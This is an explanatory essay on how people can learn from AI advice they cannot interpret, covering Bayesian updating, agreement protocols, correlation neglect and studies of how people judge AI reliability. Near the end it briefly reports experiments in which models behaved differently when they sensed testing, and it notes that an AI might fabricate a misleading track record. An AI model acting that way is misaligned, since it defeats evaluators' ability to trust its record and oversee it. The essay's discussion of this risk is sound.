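# What a person can learn from AI advice they cannot interpret

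## What "uninterpretable" and "information transfer" mean

People now take advice from AI systems on whether a patient has a disease, whether an applicant will repay a loan, or which move to make in a game. Such advice is uninterpretable when the recipient cannot work out its reasons, its reliability or its meaning. Philosophers of science, economists and experimental psychologists have all studied this situation, mostly under different names. They share an interest in when such advice can change what a person believes or does, and whether the person is better off for it.

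Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and is unsure whether he is ill. She enters the test results into a diagnostic system, which returns only the word "ill". This is a bare recommendation, with no explanation or level of confidence. She may well complain that she cannot interpret it, but she could mean quite different things by that.

She may not know the system's reasons, so she understands the claim that this patient has this disease but can't see what in the test results led to it. She may not know how reliable the system is, meaning how often it is right when it returns "ill". Or she may not know what the output means. "Ill" could refer to the disease she is testing for, to any abnormality, or to a high risk of disease within five years, and nothing on the screen shows which.

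These gaps can occur separately. A doctor who diagnoses from a printed card that says "anyone over 60 with a cough is ill" can follow all of the reasoning and still have no idea how often the rule is right. If she instead uses a sealed machine whose diagnoses have been checked for ten years, she can know how often it is right without being able to follow its reasoning.

### A forecast, a chess move and a string of symbols

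Few people who hear of a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" could follow the computation behind the figure, but its reliability is easier to check. Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004) report in *Verification of National Weather Service forecasts of maximum/minimum temperature* that the US National Weather Service had by then spent about thirty years routinely checking a sample of its forecasts, including rain probabilities. The figure's meaning is less clear. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) point out in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* that the statement leaves open which class of events the 30% refers to. They asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what they took it to mean. The Europeans preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". The correct reading, that at least a trace of rain falls in 30% of comparable cases, came last in every European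 city. The weather service's record is of little use to someone who misreads the figure as a duration or an area, because its rain forecasts are checked against whether rain fell.

When a chess program recommends a quiet rook move, a club player has a different gap in his understanding. He knows what the move is, and he knows from the program's results that its moves are usually good. He lacks only the reasons for this one, which a grandmaster may see at once.

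If the advice is a string of symbols, such as "K7 R2 R2 0", the recipient cannot tell what it claims, so he cannot look for the grounds of the claim. Even if the manufacturer guaranteed that 95% of such strings are correct, he would not know what to believe about the patient unless he could match past strings with what happened to past patients.

Many real outputs fall between the clear word and the bare string. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, separates what a climate simulation prints from what scientists make of it. The simulation outputs a number, 0.44. Read as a description of the model, the number gives what he calls an outcome, which is that the model's sea level rises by 0.44 metres on global average over some period. The result comes last, when scientists conclude that a certain emissions scenario would raise the real sea level by about that much. Someone can have the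 number without knowing what quantity it measures, or know the quantity in the model without having grounds for a claim about the real sea.

A system's reliability is seldom one fixed figure. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that one can compare a doctor with a system across the whole population, the local community or the patients with a particular disease. These comparisons may give conflicting results, with no obvious reason to prefer one of them. Updates make this worse. If a system is updated between two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, a doctor may enter the same inputs for both and get different diagnoses, and the newer diagnosis need not be the correct one. She may also not learn about the change even if it is documented. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a clinician who has the update documentation in principle but no realistic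 chance to read it during acute care.

### One calculation

Suppose now that the doctor does know how reliable the system is. She wants to know the state, which is whether the patient is ill or healthy. Her prior is the probability she gives to illness before she consults the system. It is 20%, because about one in five patients like this one has the disease. The likelihood is the probability of a given message in each state. Here, the system flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Her posterior is the probability she gives to illness once she has the message.

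It is easiest to count. Of 100 such patients 20 are ill, and the system flags 18 of them. The other 80 are healthy, and it flags 8 of those. So 26 patients carry a flag, and 18 of the 26 are ill, which is 69%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for this kind of revision, gives the same answer:

P(ill | flag) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The absence of a flag also lowers the probability of illness, from 20% to a little under 3%, because only 2 of the 74 patients without a flag are ill.

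The 90% describes the system, so the doctor would be wrong to treat it as the chance that this patient is ill. The difference between the two figures is much larger for a rarer disease. If her prior were 1%, a flag from the same system would raise her estimate only to about 8%.

The calculation uses two numbers that describe the system's reliability, but not the system's reasons. If she knew only that the system flags 90% of ill patients, she could not calculate a posterior. If it also flagged 90% of healthy patients, a flag would leave her estimate at 20%, because ill and healthy patients would be equally likely to be flagged. Before calculating anything, she also has to know which fact about the patient the 90% and the 10% refer to.

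### Four things "transfer" can mean

Information transfer from the system to the doctor means that something about her now depends on what the system detected about the patient. This could be her belief, her decision, the quality of her decision, or what she can do later without the system.

Advice can change a person's belief without changing her decision. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes a decision-maker who switches to "positive" only when her posterior reaches one half. If the doctor uses that threshold for treatment, 69% is enough for her to treat. But if a weaker system flags 60% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, a flag raises her estimate that the patient is ill only from 20% to 33%. She has learned something about the patient, but she still doesn't treat. The decision depends on the threshold as well as the message, so a doctor who operates only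 above 80% would not operate on the stronger system's 69% either.

Conversely, if the hospital requires her to treat everyone the system flags, her decisions follow the system whether or not she believes it.

Advice can change a decision without improving it. Suppose she counts a missed illness and a needless treatment as equally bad, as a threshold of one half implies. Without the system, she treats none of the 100 patients and makes 20 mistakes. If she follows the flags of the system in the calculation, she misses 2 ill patients and treats 8 healthy ones, so her mistakes fall to 10. Now suppose the system actually flags 60% of healthy patients, while she believes it flags 10%. She still puts the probability of illness after a flag at 69% and treats everyone flagged, but now she treats 48 healthy people and misses 2 ill ones, making 50 mistakes. The true probability of illness after a flag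 is 27%, which is below her threshold, so she should have treated nobody. An observer who recorded only her beliefs and decisions would see the same strong effect of each flag in both cases.

"Better" here has to mean better over many cases, so the 8 healthy patients treated on the good system's advice do not show that following it was a mistake.

A system can improve a person's decisions without teaching her to make better ones on her own. Suppose the doctor works with the good system for a year, making 10 mistakes per 100 patients, and then it is taken away. If she goes back to 20, the system improved her decisions but taught her nothing about diagnosis. If she has noticed that the flags go with a certain pattern in the blood results, and can now find that pattern herself, she keeps some of the gain. The only way to tell is to test her after the system is removed. In either case, she may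 still know how far to trust the flags, but that doesn't help her diagnose a patient without one.

People disagree about whether a model that nobody understands can teach anyone about the world. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the worry that a model seems to give understanding of its target only if people can understand the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues instead that understanding a phenomenon does not require a simple or transparent model. Even a transparent model can fail to explain its target. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine describe a molecular biologist who wants to know how genetic mutations cause a disease. She may find a decision tree as unhelpful as a neural network, even though she can read every branch, because neither sheds light on the mechanism. They call this problem link opacity. It suggests that showing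 people the AI's reasons, even accurate ones, is different from teaching them about the subject.

### The definitions in use

Philosophers usually start from the definitions in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are opaque to humans in this way, because the computations are too fast and too complex for anyone to reproduce. He said that which elements are epistemically relevant depends on the kind of process. He also noted that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to keep.

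On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a particular person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies the idea to machine learning with the example of a bank's loan-risk system. The teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what to enter in each field and which output to pass to the back office. The engineer who maintains the system needs to know the parameters or internal representations that turn the inputs into that output. The system can therefore be transparent enough for the teller but opaque to the engineer, even though the engineer knows far more about it.

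Beisbart objects that a central part of the definition is unclear. A scientist can know something about every step when a simulation is divided into a few large ones, but if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) had offered a more exact version, in which a process is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification. Beisbart finds that too narrow as well, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Treating opacity as a matter of degree works better for advice, because an explanation usually gives some of the reasons but rarely all of them.

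All these versions concern how an output comes about, so opacity chiefly leaves people without the reasons for the output. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing an opaque simulation if the process is reliable, and that evidence of reliability can come from outside the process, for instance from its history of successes and failures. Hatherley accepts that this would settle the doctor's problem if the system were reliable, but replies that in many clinics it is unclear whether the doctor or the system is more reliable.

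Meaning has had less attention, and most of that has gone to what happens inside the model. Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reads this as implying that no one can tell how the model represents a phenomenon. Facchini and Termine have a similar category, semantic opacity, and hold that it is logically independent of access opacity, a person's limited grasp of how the system is built and works. But a doctor is concerned with the meaning of the message she receives, and she can understand the word "ill" even if nobody can attach a meaning to the numbers in the network that produced it.

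*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST and now under revision, comes closer to describing the message itself. It uses "explainability" for a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output, and it treats reliability separately. But a few lines later it also says that interpretability answers why the system reached a decision, so the term covers both reasons and meaning.

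Economists tend to define "uninterpretable" by what the person sees. For Li and colleagues, an AI is interpretable if the decision-maker sees the features it uses as well as its recommendation, and uninterpretable if she sees only the recommendation. Their formal model sets a stricter standard for interpretability, under which she must also see which feature the AI treats as decisive. By that standard, a radiologist whose system marks several abnormalities on an image without showing how much weight each carries still faces an uninterpretable AI. With either kind of AI, the decision-maker knows what the recommendation refers to and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, which requires some view of how skilled the AI is. Their model therefore does not describe a doctor who has no idea how often a diagnosis of "ill" is correct.

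## Learning from a prediction without its reasons

A doctor who knows what a flag refers to, and how often the system flags ill patients and healthy ones, lacks only the system's reasons. She can still update her estimate that a patient is ill, as she did when a flag raised it from 20% to 69%. Under some fairly strict assumptions, she can also expect to make better decisions. But if she and the system exchange only their estimates, both may fail to learn something that their combined evidence would settle.

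### A message she is free to ignore

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out how to compare sources of information by their usefulness for decisions. His result implies that a message never lowers the expected quality of a person's decisions if she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the best expected result. She can always keep the decision she would have made without the message, so she changes it only when her revised beliefs make another action better in expectation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a message as the expected loss that an ideal user could avoid by having it. For the same reason, this value can be zero but never negative.

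The two diagnostic systems from the last section show both cases. The stronger one, which flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, halves the doctor's mistakes. The weaker one, which flags 60% and 30%, never moves her estimate of the chance of illness past her threshold for treatment, so it doesn't help her but does no harm.

Blackwell's full theorem compares one source with another. One system is at least as useful as a second to every decision-maker, whatever her prior and however she weighs the possible errors, exactly when someone could produce the second system's output by adding random noise to the first's. Someone could imitate the weaker system here by passing on about 64% of the stronger system's flags and flagging about 26% of the patients it left unflagged, both chosen at random. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. A system that flags 99% of ill and 30% of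 healthy patients misses almost no ill patients, but it flags 24 healthy people in every 100 patients. It is a better choice than the 90%-and-10% system for a doctor who thinks a missed illness is twenty times as bad as a needless treatment, but not for one who counts the two errors equally.

The theorem doesn't require the doctor to know the system's reasons, but it does require her to know more than its hit rate. Amin and colleagues point out that if she has evidence of her own, she must also know how her evidence and the system's depend on each other. The theorem also assumes that reading the message takes no time, effort or money, and that nobody else changes their behaviour because she has it.

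Her payoff must also depend only on her decision and the state. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) studies a decision-maker who also cares whether the AI was right. If he is especially afraid of being wrong when the AI was right, a tiny improvement in the AI can lead him to copy it and ignore his own evidence. His decisions then become less accurate, even though he is doing what is best for himself.

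### Exchanging nothing but probabilities

The doctor may have noticed things the system has no access to, so it makes sense to let her respond to its prediction. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

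In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) described how two such people can reach the agreement that Aumann's theorem requires. The two people take turns stating their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis restate their result in *Rational Dialogues* (2023): such a dialogue always reaches a point after which neither person changes their mind, and at that point they agree.

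Aumann gives a small example that can be turned into a dialogue of this kind. Suppose there are four equally likely types of patient, W, X, Y and Z, and only W and Z have the disease. The doctor's examination separates W and X from Y and Z. The system's test detects only Z. The patient is a W. The doctor knows that he is a W or an X, so she gives a 50% chance of disease. The system has ruled out only Z, so it gives 33%. The two figures differ even though each side could work out the other's.

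The doctor and the system now state these figures in turn. The doctor's 50% carries no information, because she would give it for any patient. From the system's 33%, she learns that the patient is not a Z. If he were a Y, she would now know it and drop to 0%. She repeats 50% instead, which rules out Y, and the system's figure rises to 50%. Her second statement was informative even though her number had not changed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before they agree.

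The doctor and the system must eventually agree. Once exchanging figures reveals nothing more, the doctor would give the same figure in every case the exchange has not ruled out. Her figure must therefore equal the overall probability of illness across those cases. The system's figure must equal that same probability, so the two figures match.

This can be slow, because a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagines two people who each toss the same coin. They don't know its bias and start out thinking every bias equally likely. The one who sees heads gives 2/3 for heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives 1/3. If they know that each had one toss, they both move to 1/2 after comparing estimates. But someone who saw three heads and a tail would also give 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight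 to their own estimate, and they need to compare estimates again, possibly several times, before they agree.

The assumption of a common prior is harder to defend. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors in calculating them. There is even less reason to expect a doctor and a trained model to start from the same prior.

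### The two coins

A human and an AI can agree perfectly and still learn nothing from each other's predictions. Suppose the human sees one fair coin, the AI sees another, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. The human sees heads. The AI's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she gives 50%. The AI gives 50% for the same reason. Each would have given 50% however their own coin had landed, so neither figure helps the other work out whether the coins match. Repeating the figures would not help. If either had said how their coin landed, the other could have worked out the answer for certain.

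Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that two people can agree without reaching the conclusion they would reach by sharing their evidence directly, but they also showed that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process takes both people in one step to the figure that direct sharing would give. To see why, suppose the human's coin lands heads 51% of the time. The AI would then give a 51% chance of a match if its own coin showed heads, and 49% if it showed tails. The human could tell from the figure which side the AI had seen, and so would know whether the coins matched. But she would have to know the exact bias, and the AI would have to report the exact figure. If it rounded to the nearest 10%, she would see 50% either way. So although agreement rarely fails when figures are exact, a little rounding makes it fail just as badly in many similar cases.

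### When agreement is also accurate

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) looked for a condition that rules out the two coins in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two readings of the same X-ray are an extreme example. The coins are the opposite, because seeing only the AI's coin does nothing to reduce the expected squared error of a guess about whether they match, but seeing it after the human's coin reduces that error from 1/4 to zero.

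Two Bayesians who nearly agree are also close to the figure they would reach by pooling all their evidence, provided that the evidence on the two sides consists of substitutes and remains so however far the conversation has narrowed down what each side saw. If the average squared gap between their figures is at most 4ε, the average squared distance of each from the pooled figure is at most 10ε^(1/3). If the condition is slightly violated, the bound worsens only by the size of the violation.

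The guarantee is loose, though. It ensures that each figure is typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled one only if the two figures typically lie within about 0.006 points of each other. Many real conversations may do better than this worst case.

In practice, nobody carries out full Bayesian reasoning about a complicated patient. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a much weaker requirement, calibration within the conversation. Calibration means that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, 60% of patients should turn out to be ill across all the days on which the doctor said 40% and the system answered 60%. The same must hold for every other pair of successive figures, and for the doctor's answers to the system as well.

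This is enough to bring the two into agreement. On the days just described, a forecaster who stayed at 40% would have an average squared error of 0.28, while the 60% forecast has 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Each round in which the two clearly disagree therefore reduces the error by a clear amount, and since the error cannot fall below zero, the number of such rounds is limited. On all but a fraction δ of days, the two come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This bound doesn't depend on how much data either side has. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already established that property for true Bayesians in 2005.

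To bring the doctor's and the system's predictions within 10 percentage points of each other on 90% of days, however, the bound is 1,000 rounds, too many to be practical for a doctor. Alternatively, they can exchange only the action each thinks best, such as a particular test or treatment, and stop when each rates the other's choice as nearly as good as its own, which lowers the bound to 100 rounds. The doctor has to meet the calibration requirement unaided, although an algorithm can make any predictive model meet it.

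Calibration does not solve the two-coin problem, because two parties who say 50% every day are perfectly calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds another condition. Whenever some rule that uses both sides' evidence predicts better than a constant guess, some rule that uses only one side's evidence must also predict at least slightly better than that guess. The coins violate this condition because they determine the outcome together, but seeing only one of them does not help predict it.

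If the condition holds, and each side's predictions are at least as accurate as the best rules available on its own evidence, the final predictions are at least as accurate as the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use both sides' evidence. Neither side has to understand the other's evidence, which may include things that are hard to encode, such as a patient's mood or smell. Collina and colleagues also show that two Bayesians who agree always predict at least as well as the best linear formula on their combined evidence, whatever their common prior. The coin example is consistent with this result because the best linear formula for predicting whether two fair coins match is a constant 50%.

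### Right 80% of the time, right 70% of the time

Most people who use an AI have their own view, see the AI's answer, and decide without rounds of dialogue. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a human is right 70% of the time, and they disagree. The chance that the AI is right in such a case depends on how often they get the same questions wrong, so it may not be 80% and can't be worked out from the two accuracy rates alone.

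| Out of 100 cases | Both right | Only AI right | Only human right | Both wrong | AI's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wrong whenever the AI is | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Errors independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 63% |
| Never both wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 60% |

The first and last rows are the extremes, so the AI could be right in anywhere from 60% to 100% of disagreements. In every row, there are 10 more cases where only the AI is right than cases where only the human is right, because that is the difference between their accuracies. The AI is therefore right in more than half of the disagreements, however their errors overlap. If the human has only the two answers and cannot tell one disagreement from another, her best policy is to go with the AI every time. She will then be right 80% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

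She may be able to tell disagreements apart if one answer is more common than the other. Lagziel and Tsodikovich worked out the best policy for two advisers with independent errors. Leaving out their extra payoffs for beating or matching the AI, the policy is to compare odds. The AI's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and hers are 7 to 3, so when they disagree, the odds favour the AI by 12 to 7 before counting how common each answer is. If more than about 63% of patients are healthy, that outweighs the AI's advantage, and she should settle every disagreement as "healthy". With 70% healthy, she would treat only when both say "ill", and would be right 82.6% of the time.

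Amin and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which a disease affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each independently flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of illness only to 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. A treatment that requires a 50% probability of illness is therefore justified only when both flag the patient.

If both answers are equally common, the human contributes only if her confidence varies from case to case and she can tell when it is high. Suppose she averages 70% because she recognises the condition in half the cases, where she is right 90% of the time, and guesses in the other half. The AI is right 80% of the time in both. She should keep her own answer when she recognises the condition and take the AI's when she doesn't, which makes her right in 85% of cases. Suppose the AI's accuracy also varies, independently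 of hers, from 95% in half the cases to 65% in the rest. If the AI reports which cases are which, she can follow whichever of them is more confident and be right in about 86% of cases. Her own average accuracy is 70% throughout, but she now knows which of her answers are more likely to be right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In these calculations, the human knew how the errors were related. In practice, she cannot tell from a bare recommendation whether the AI used the evidence she has already taken into account. Suppose a doctor is 50% confident in a diagnosis, then reads an X-ray and becomes 70% confident. An AI reads the same X-ray the same way and also gives 70%. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she will move to about 84%, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.

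Amin and colleagues built a model around this mistake, which psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. There is a large pool of small clues about some quantity. The human has seen some of the clues and the AI has seen some, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. She knows how good the AI is but treats its estimate as independent of hers. Let s be the strength of what she has without the AI, meaning her prior and her own clues together, and let a be the strength of the AI's clues. (Strength is the inverse of variance.) Without the AI her expected squared error is 1/s. With it, the error is

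1/(s + a) + 2λa/(s + a)²

where the second term is the price of the overlap. Comparing the two expressions shows that the AI helps her only if a is greater than s(2λ − 1). If less than half of its clues are old news to her, this always holds, and even a weak AI is useful. If more than half are, a weak AI makes her worse.

Suppose her prior and her clues each have strength 1, and she has already seen two thirds of the AI's clues. Her error without the AI is 0.500. An AI of strength 0.3 would reduce her error to 0.491 if she used it perfectly, but because she counts the shared clues twice, her error rises to 0.510. The AI starts to help her when its strength passes about 0.67. Above about 1.11, it does better alone than she does with its help. If she had already seen more than three quarters of its clues, the two together would not beat the better of them alone at any AI strength.

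This doesn't contradict Blackwell, since the doctor in the model has a false belief about how the two estimates relate. An ideal user would always gain from the AI's new clues and, if she had clues of her own, would never do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves, but this holds only if people never learn to correct for the overlap. They also argue that improving the AI would not by itself reduce the overlap, because the AI would draw more clues, both familiar and new, from the same accessible pool. A new kind of sensor could reduce the overlap.

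An explanation can be useful to a doctor who already knows how reliable the AI is. If it shows that the AI relied on the X-ray, she knows not to count the X-ray twice, once in her own judgment and once in the AI's prediction. A record of how often she and the AI were each right when they disagreed would also help with this problem, without any explanation.

### Learning what a stated confidence is worth

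An AI that reports its confidence in each case gives a person more information, but that confidence can mislead her even when it is calibrated. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance of illness to 30 patients, of whom 12 are ill, and 60% to another 40, of whom 24 are ill. It is perfectly calibrated. But among patients the doctor herself suspected of being ill, 9 of the 10 given 40% are ill, and only 21 of the 30 given 60%. For these patients, a higher figure from the system means a lower chance of illness, so a doctor who trusts high figures more will go wrong.

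In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) ask how much faster a person could learn to use an AI's confidence figures if they were perfectly aligned with the person's own confidence. Alignment is perfect if, whenever both the person and the AI are at least as confident of a "yes" in one case as in another, the true probability of "yes" is also at least as high in the first case.

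The measure of learning here is regret, the total benefit a learner loses over T cases by not having known the best policy from the start. Let H be the number of confidence levels the human distinguishes and B the number the AI reports. Without any assumption about alignment, the learner may have to find out separately what to do for each combination of her confidence level and the AI's. Whatever method she uses, her expected regret in some situations is at least of the order of √(H × B × T).

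Under perfect alignment she needs to find only one cut-off for each of her own confidence levels, and she should decide "yes" whenever the AI's confidence is above it. A simple algorithm that learns these cut-offs has regret of at most the order of √(H × T × log T). Doubling the number of confidence levels the AI reports raises the bound without alignment by about 41% but doesn't change this one. If H is small enough relative to the number of cases, and the AI's possible confidence values are countable, the bound falls further, to the order of √(T × log T). Under all of these bounds, regret per case shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, so alignment mainly affects how long learning takes.

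Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran their algorithm on records from two experiments. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game. In the other, 471 people made 15,063 predictions about, for example, the period of a painting or whether a text was sarcastic. Alignment was imperfect in these data, but the algorithm still had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, except on a task about people's incomes. It needed only that the chance of a "yes" rose with the AI's figure at a given level of human confidence, and this often did not hold on the income task. Because the learners were algorithms run on recorded choices, the result shows how much there is to gain from alignment but leaves open whether people would learn the cut-offs as quickly.

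The bounds also assume that the learner finds out the true answer after every case, whatever she decided. This is usually true for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the lab results arrive, but not for a bank that turns down a loan applicant, because it never finds out whether he would have repaid. The lower bound on regret still applies when the learner's decision can keep her from seeing the answer, but nobody has yet shown how much alignment would help in that case.

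## Messages whose meaning or reliability is unknown

The calculations so far assumed that the doctor knows what a flag refers to and how often the system is right. Without that knowledge, a message from even an excellent system can leave her belief unchanged. A few past cases with known outcomes are often enough to supply what she is missing, but AI systems don't always meet the conditions that make past cases a good guide.

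### A code with two readings

Suppose the patient again has a 20% chance of being ill, and the system again detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. This time the screen shows only "1" or "0", and nobody has told the doctor which one means illness. She thinks "1" is as likely to mean illness as "0" is, and then the screen shows "1".

If "1" means ill, an ill patient has a 90% chance of getting a "1". If "1" means healthy, he has a 10% chance. The doctor averages the two and gets 50%. For a healthy patient the chances are 10% and 90%, which also average 50%. Because "1" is equally likely whether the patient is ill or healthy, Bayes' rule leaves her estimate at 20%, so her decision doesn't change, even though the system has probably detected his state correctly.

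Now suppose a biopsy shows that an earlier patient who got a "1" was ill. That result is nine times as probable if "1" means ill as if it means healthy, so the weight she gives to the first reading rises from 50% to 90%. When the next patient gets a "1", she works out that an ill patient would get one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a healthy patient with probability 0.18. Her estimate becomes

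P(ill | "1") = (0.82 × 0.2) / (0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.8) = 0.164 / 0.308 ≈ 0.53

If she treats anyone more likely to be ill than not, she now treats this patient. After a second earlier case that fits the same reading, a "1" would put the probability of illness at 67%, compared with 69% for a doctor who had read the manual. A healthy patient who got a "0" supports that reading equally well. Each case that fits multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, and each case that doesn't fit divides them by nine, so she only has to count the cases of each kind. A track record can therefore replace an explanation of what the symbols mean.

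She can sometimes work out the code without seeing any outcomes. Because most of her patients are healthy, "1" should appear for 26% of them if it means ill and for 74% if it means healthy. If she sees three "1"s and seven "0"s, the odds that "1" means ill are about 66 to 1. This wouldn't work if half of her patients were ill, because the two symbols would then be equally common under either reading.

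*Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) describes a confusion of this balanced kind. Suppose two people share a language, except that one has swapped "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise" and so on. If nothing outside the conversation reveals the swap, they can talk indefinitely and the conversation will make sense to both.

However, the doctor's estimate of the chance of illness stays the same only if she begins by thinking "1" is as likely to mean ill as not. If she had begun 60% sure that it means ill, the first "1" would have raised her estimate to about 26%.

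### When only the reliability is unknown

Suppose instead that the screen shows the word "ill", and the doctor knows which disease it refers to but not whether the system is reliable. She thinks it is equally likely to be the system described above or a useless one that flags half of all patients at random. A flag then raises her estimate of the probability that the patient has the disease from 20% to 37%. The flag is still informative, but less so than if she knew the system was reliable.

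The flag would have no effect only if she thought the system was just as likely to be reliably wrong as reliably right. The calculation would then be the same as for the unknown code, because anyone who knows that a system is nearly always wrong can reverse its answers, which makes it as useful as one that is nearly always right.

Reliability usually takes longer to learn than the meaning of a symbol. After two cases, the doctor is 99% sure of the code, but after one correct diagnosis she is only 64% sure that she has the good system, because the useless one is right half the time. If her system gets nine out of ten diagnoses right, she can be about 97% sure. Finer distinctions need far more cases. She would typically need about 275 to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a system is right 90% of the time rather than 85%.

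### What a track record needs

A track record is useful only if the outcomes arrive in time, the new case is like the old ones, and the adviser hasn't changed.

If "ill" means the patient will develop a disease within five years, the doctor must wait up to five years to find out whether the first prediction was right. By then, the manufacturer may have replaced the system, and her good record would be of the old one.

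In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) imagines a trading system whose record stops applying. The system is trained during decades of falling interest rates and learns to hold long-dated bonds, which gain value as rates fall. Its record is excellent until rates rise. It then keeps holding the bonds and loses money, which its owners could not have predicted from the record.

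A change in the adviser can make its past record misleading. Suppose the doctor has seen two cases in which "1" went with illness, and then an update swaps the symbols without her knowing. When she next sees "1", she estimates a 67% chance of illness, but the true chance is below 3%. If she assumes that the code never changes, a longer record makes the mistake harder to correct, because she needs as many contrary cases as she had supporting ones to return to even odds. She could give older cases less weight, but then she would benefit less from a long record if the system had stayed the same.

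Juba and Sudan describe the extreme case, in which an adviser secretly tosses a coin before each answer to decide whether to give the truth or its opposite. Anyone who could see the coin would learn the truth every time. For someone who can't see it, past cases don't help, however many there are, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones.

If all three conditions hold, people can do without an explanation for decades. Brunnermeier gives the example of aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Doctors had only clinical evidence of its effects until scientists explained the mechanism in 1971, and the explanation didn't change how they prescribed it. He thinks the clinical evidence was sufficient because aspirin's effects are stable and a drug can't adapt, plan or fabricate evidence about itself. An AI agent might do all three. He cites experiments in which models behaved differently when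 they had signs that someone was testing them. The experiments took place in artificial settings and don't show how common this behaviour is in ordinary use, but a model capable of it could build up a good record in testing that doesn't predict how it behaves afterwards.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Someone with a good record of an AI's past advice must still decide which new cases are like the old ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people make this judgment by human standards. A teacher can infer that a student who gets an easy sum wrong is probably weak at maths, and that one who solves a hard problem is probably strong, because people who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux hypothesize that people reason about AI in the same way, taking a task's difficulty for humans as a guide to its difficulty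 for the AI.

The experiment used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. How hard people found a question barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right. That model is long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence about how people learn than about what AI can do.

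One group of 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers, and another group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected more mistakes on questions that people find hard. Expected mistakes rose with difficulty about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for the person, but for ChatGPT they should have risen hardly at all. Participants then saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different question, and revised their first prediction. They lowered it more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and raised it more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one.

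More feedback might correct this. In a further experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a question to a human or to the AI, and after each one saw whether their choice had answered correctly. Blue questions were easy for people, who got 78% right, while the AI got 66%. Green questions were hard for people, who got 23% right, while the AI again got 66%. Giving the blue questions to humans and the green ones to the AI was the best policy, with an average of 72% correct. Someone who saw the AI do far better on the green questions might conclude that it was more able overall and give it the blue ones too, which would lower the average to 66%.

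When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, and 55% found the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% found the best policy. So most people in both groups learned from the record, and more did so when nothing encouraged them to think of the AI as a person. The size of this difference is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

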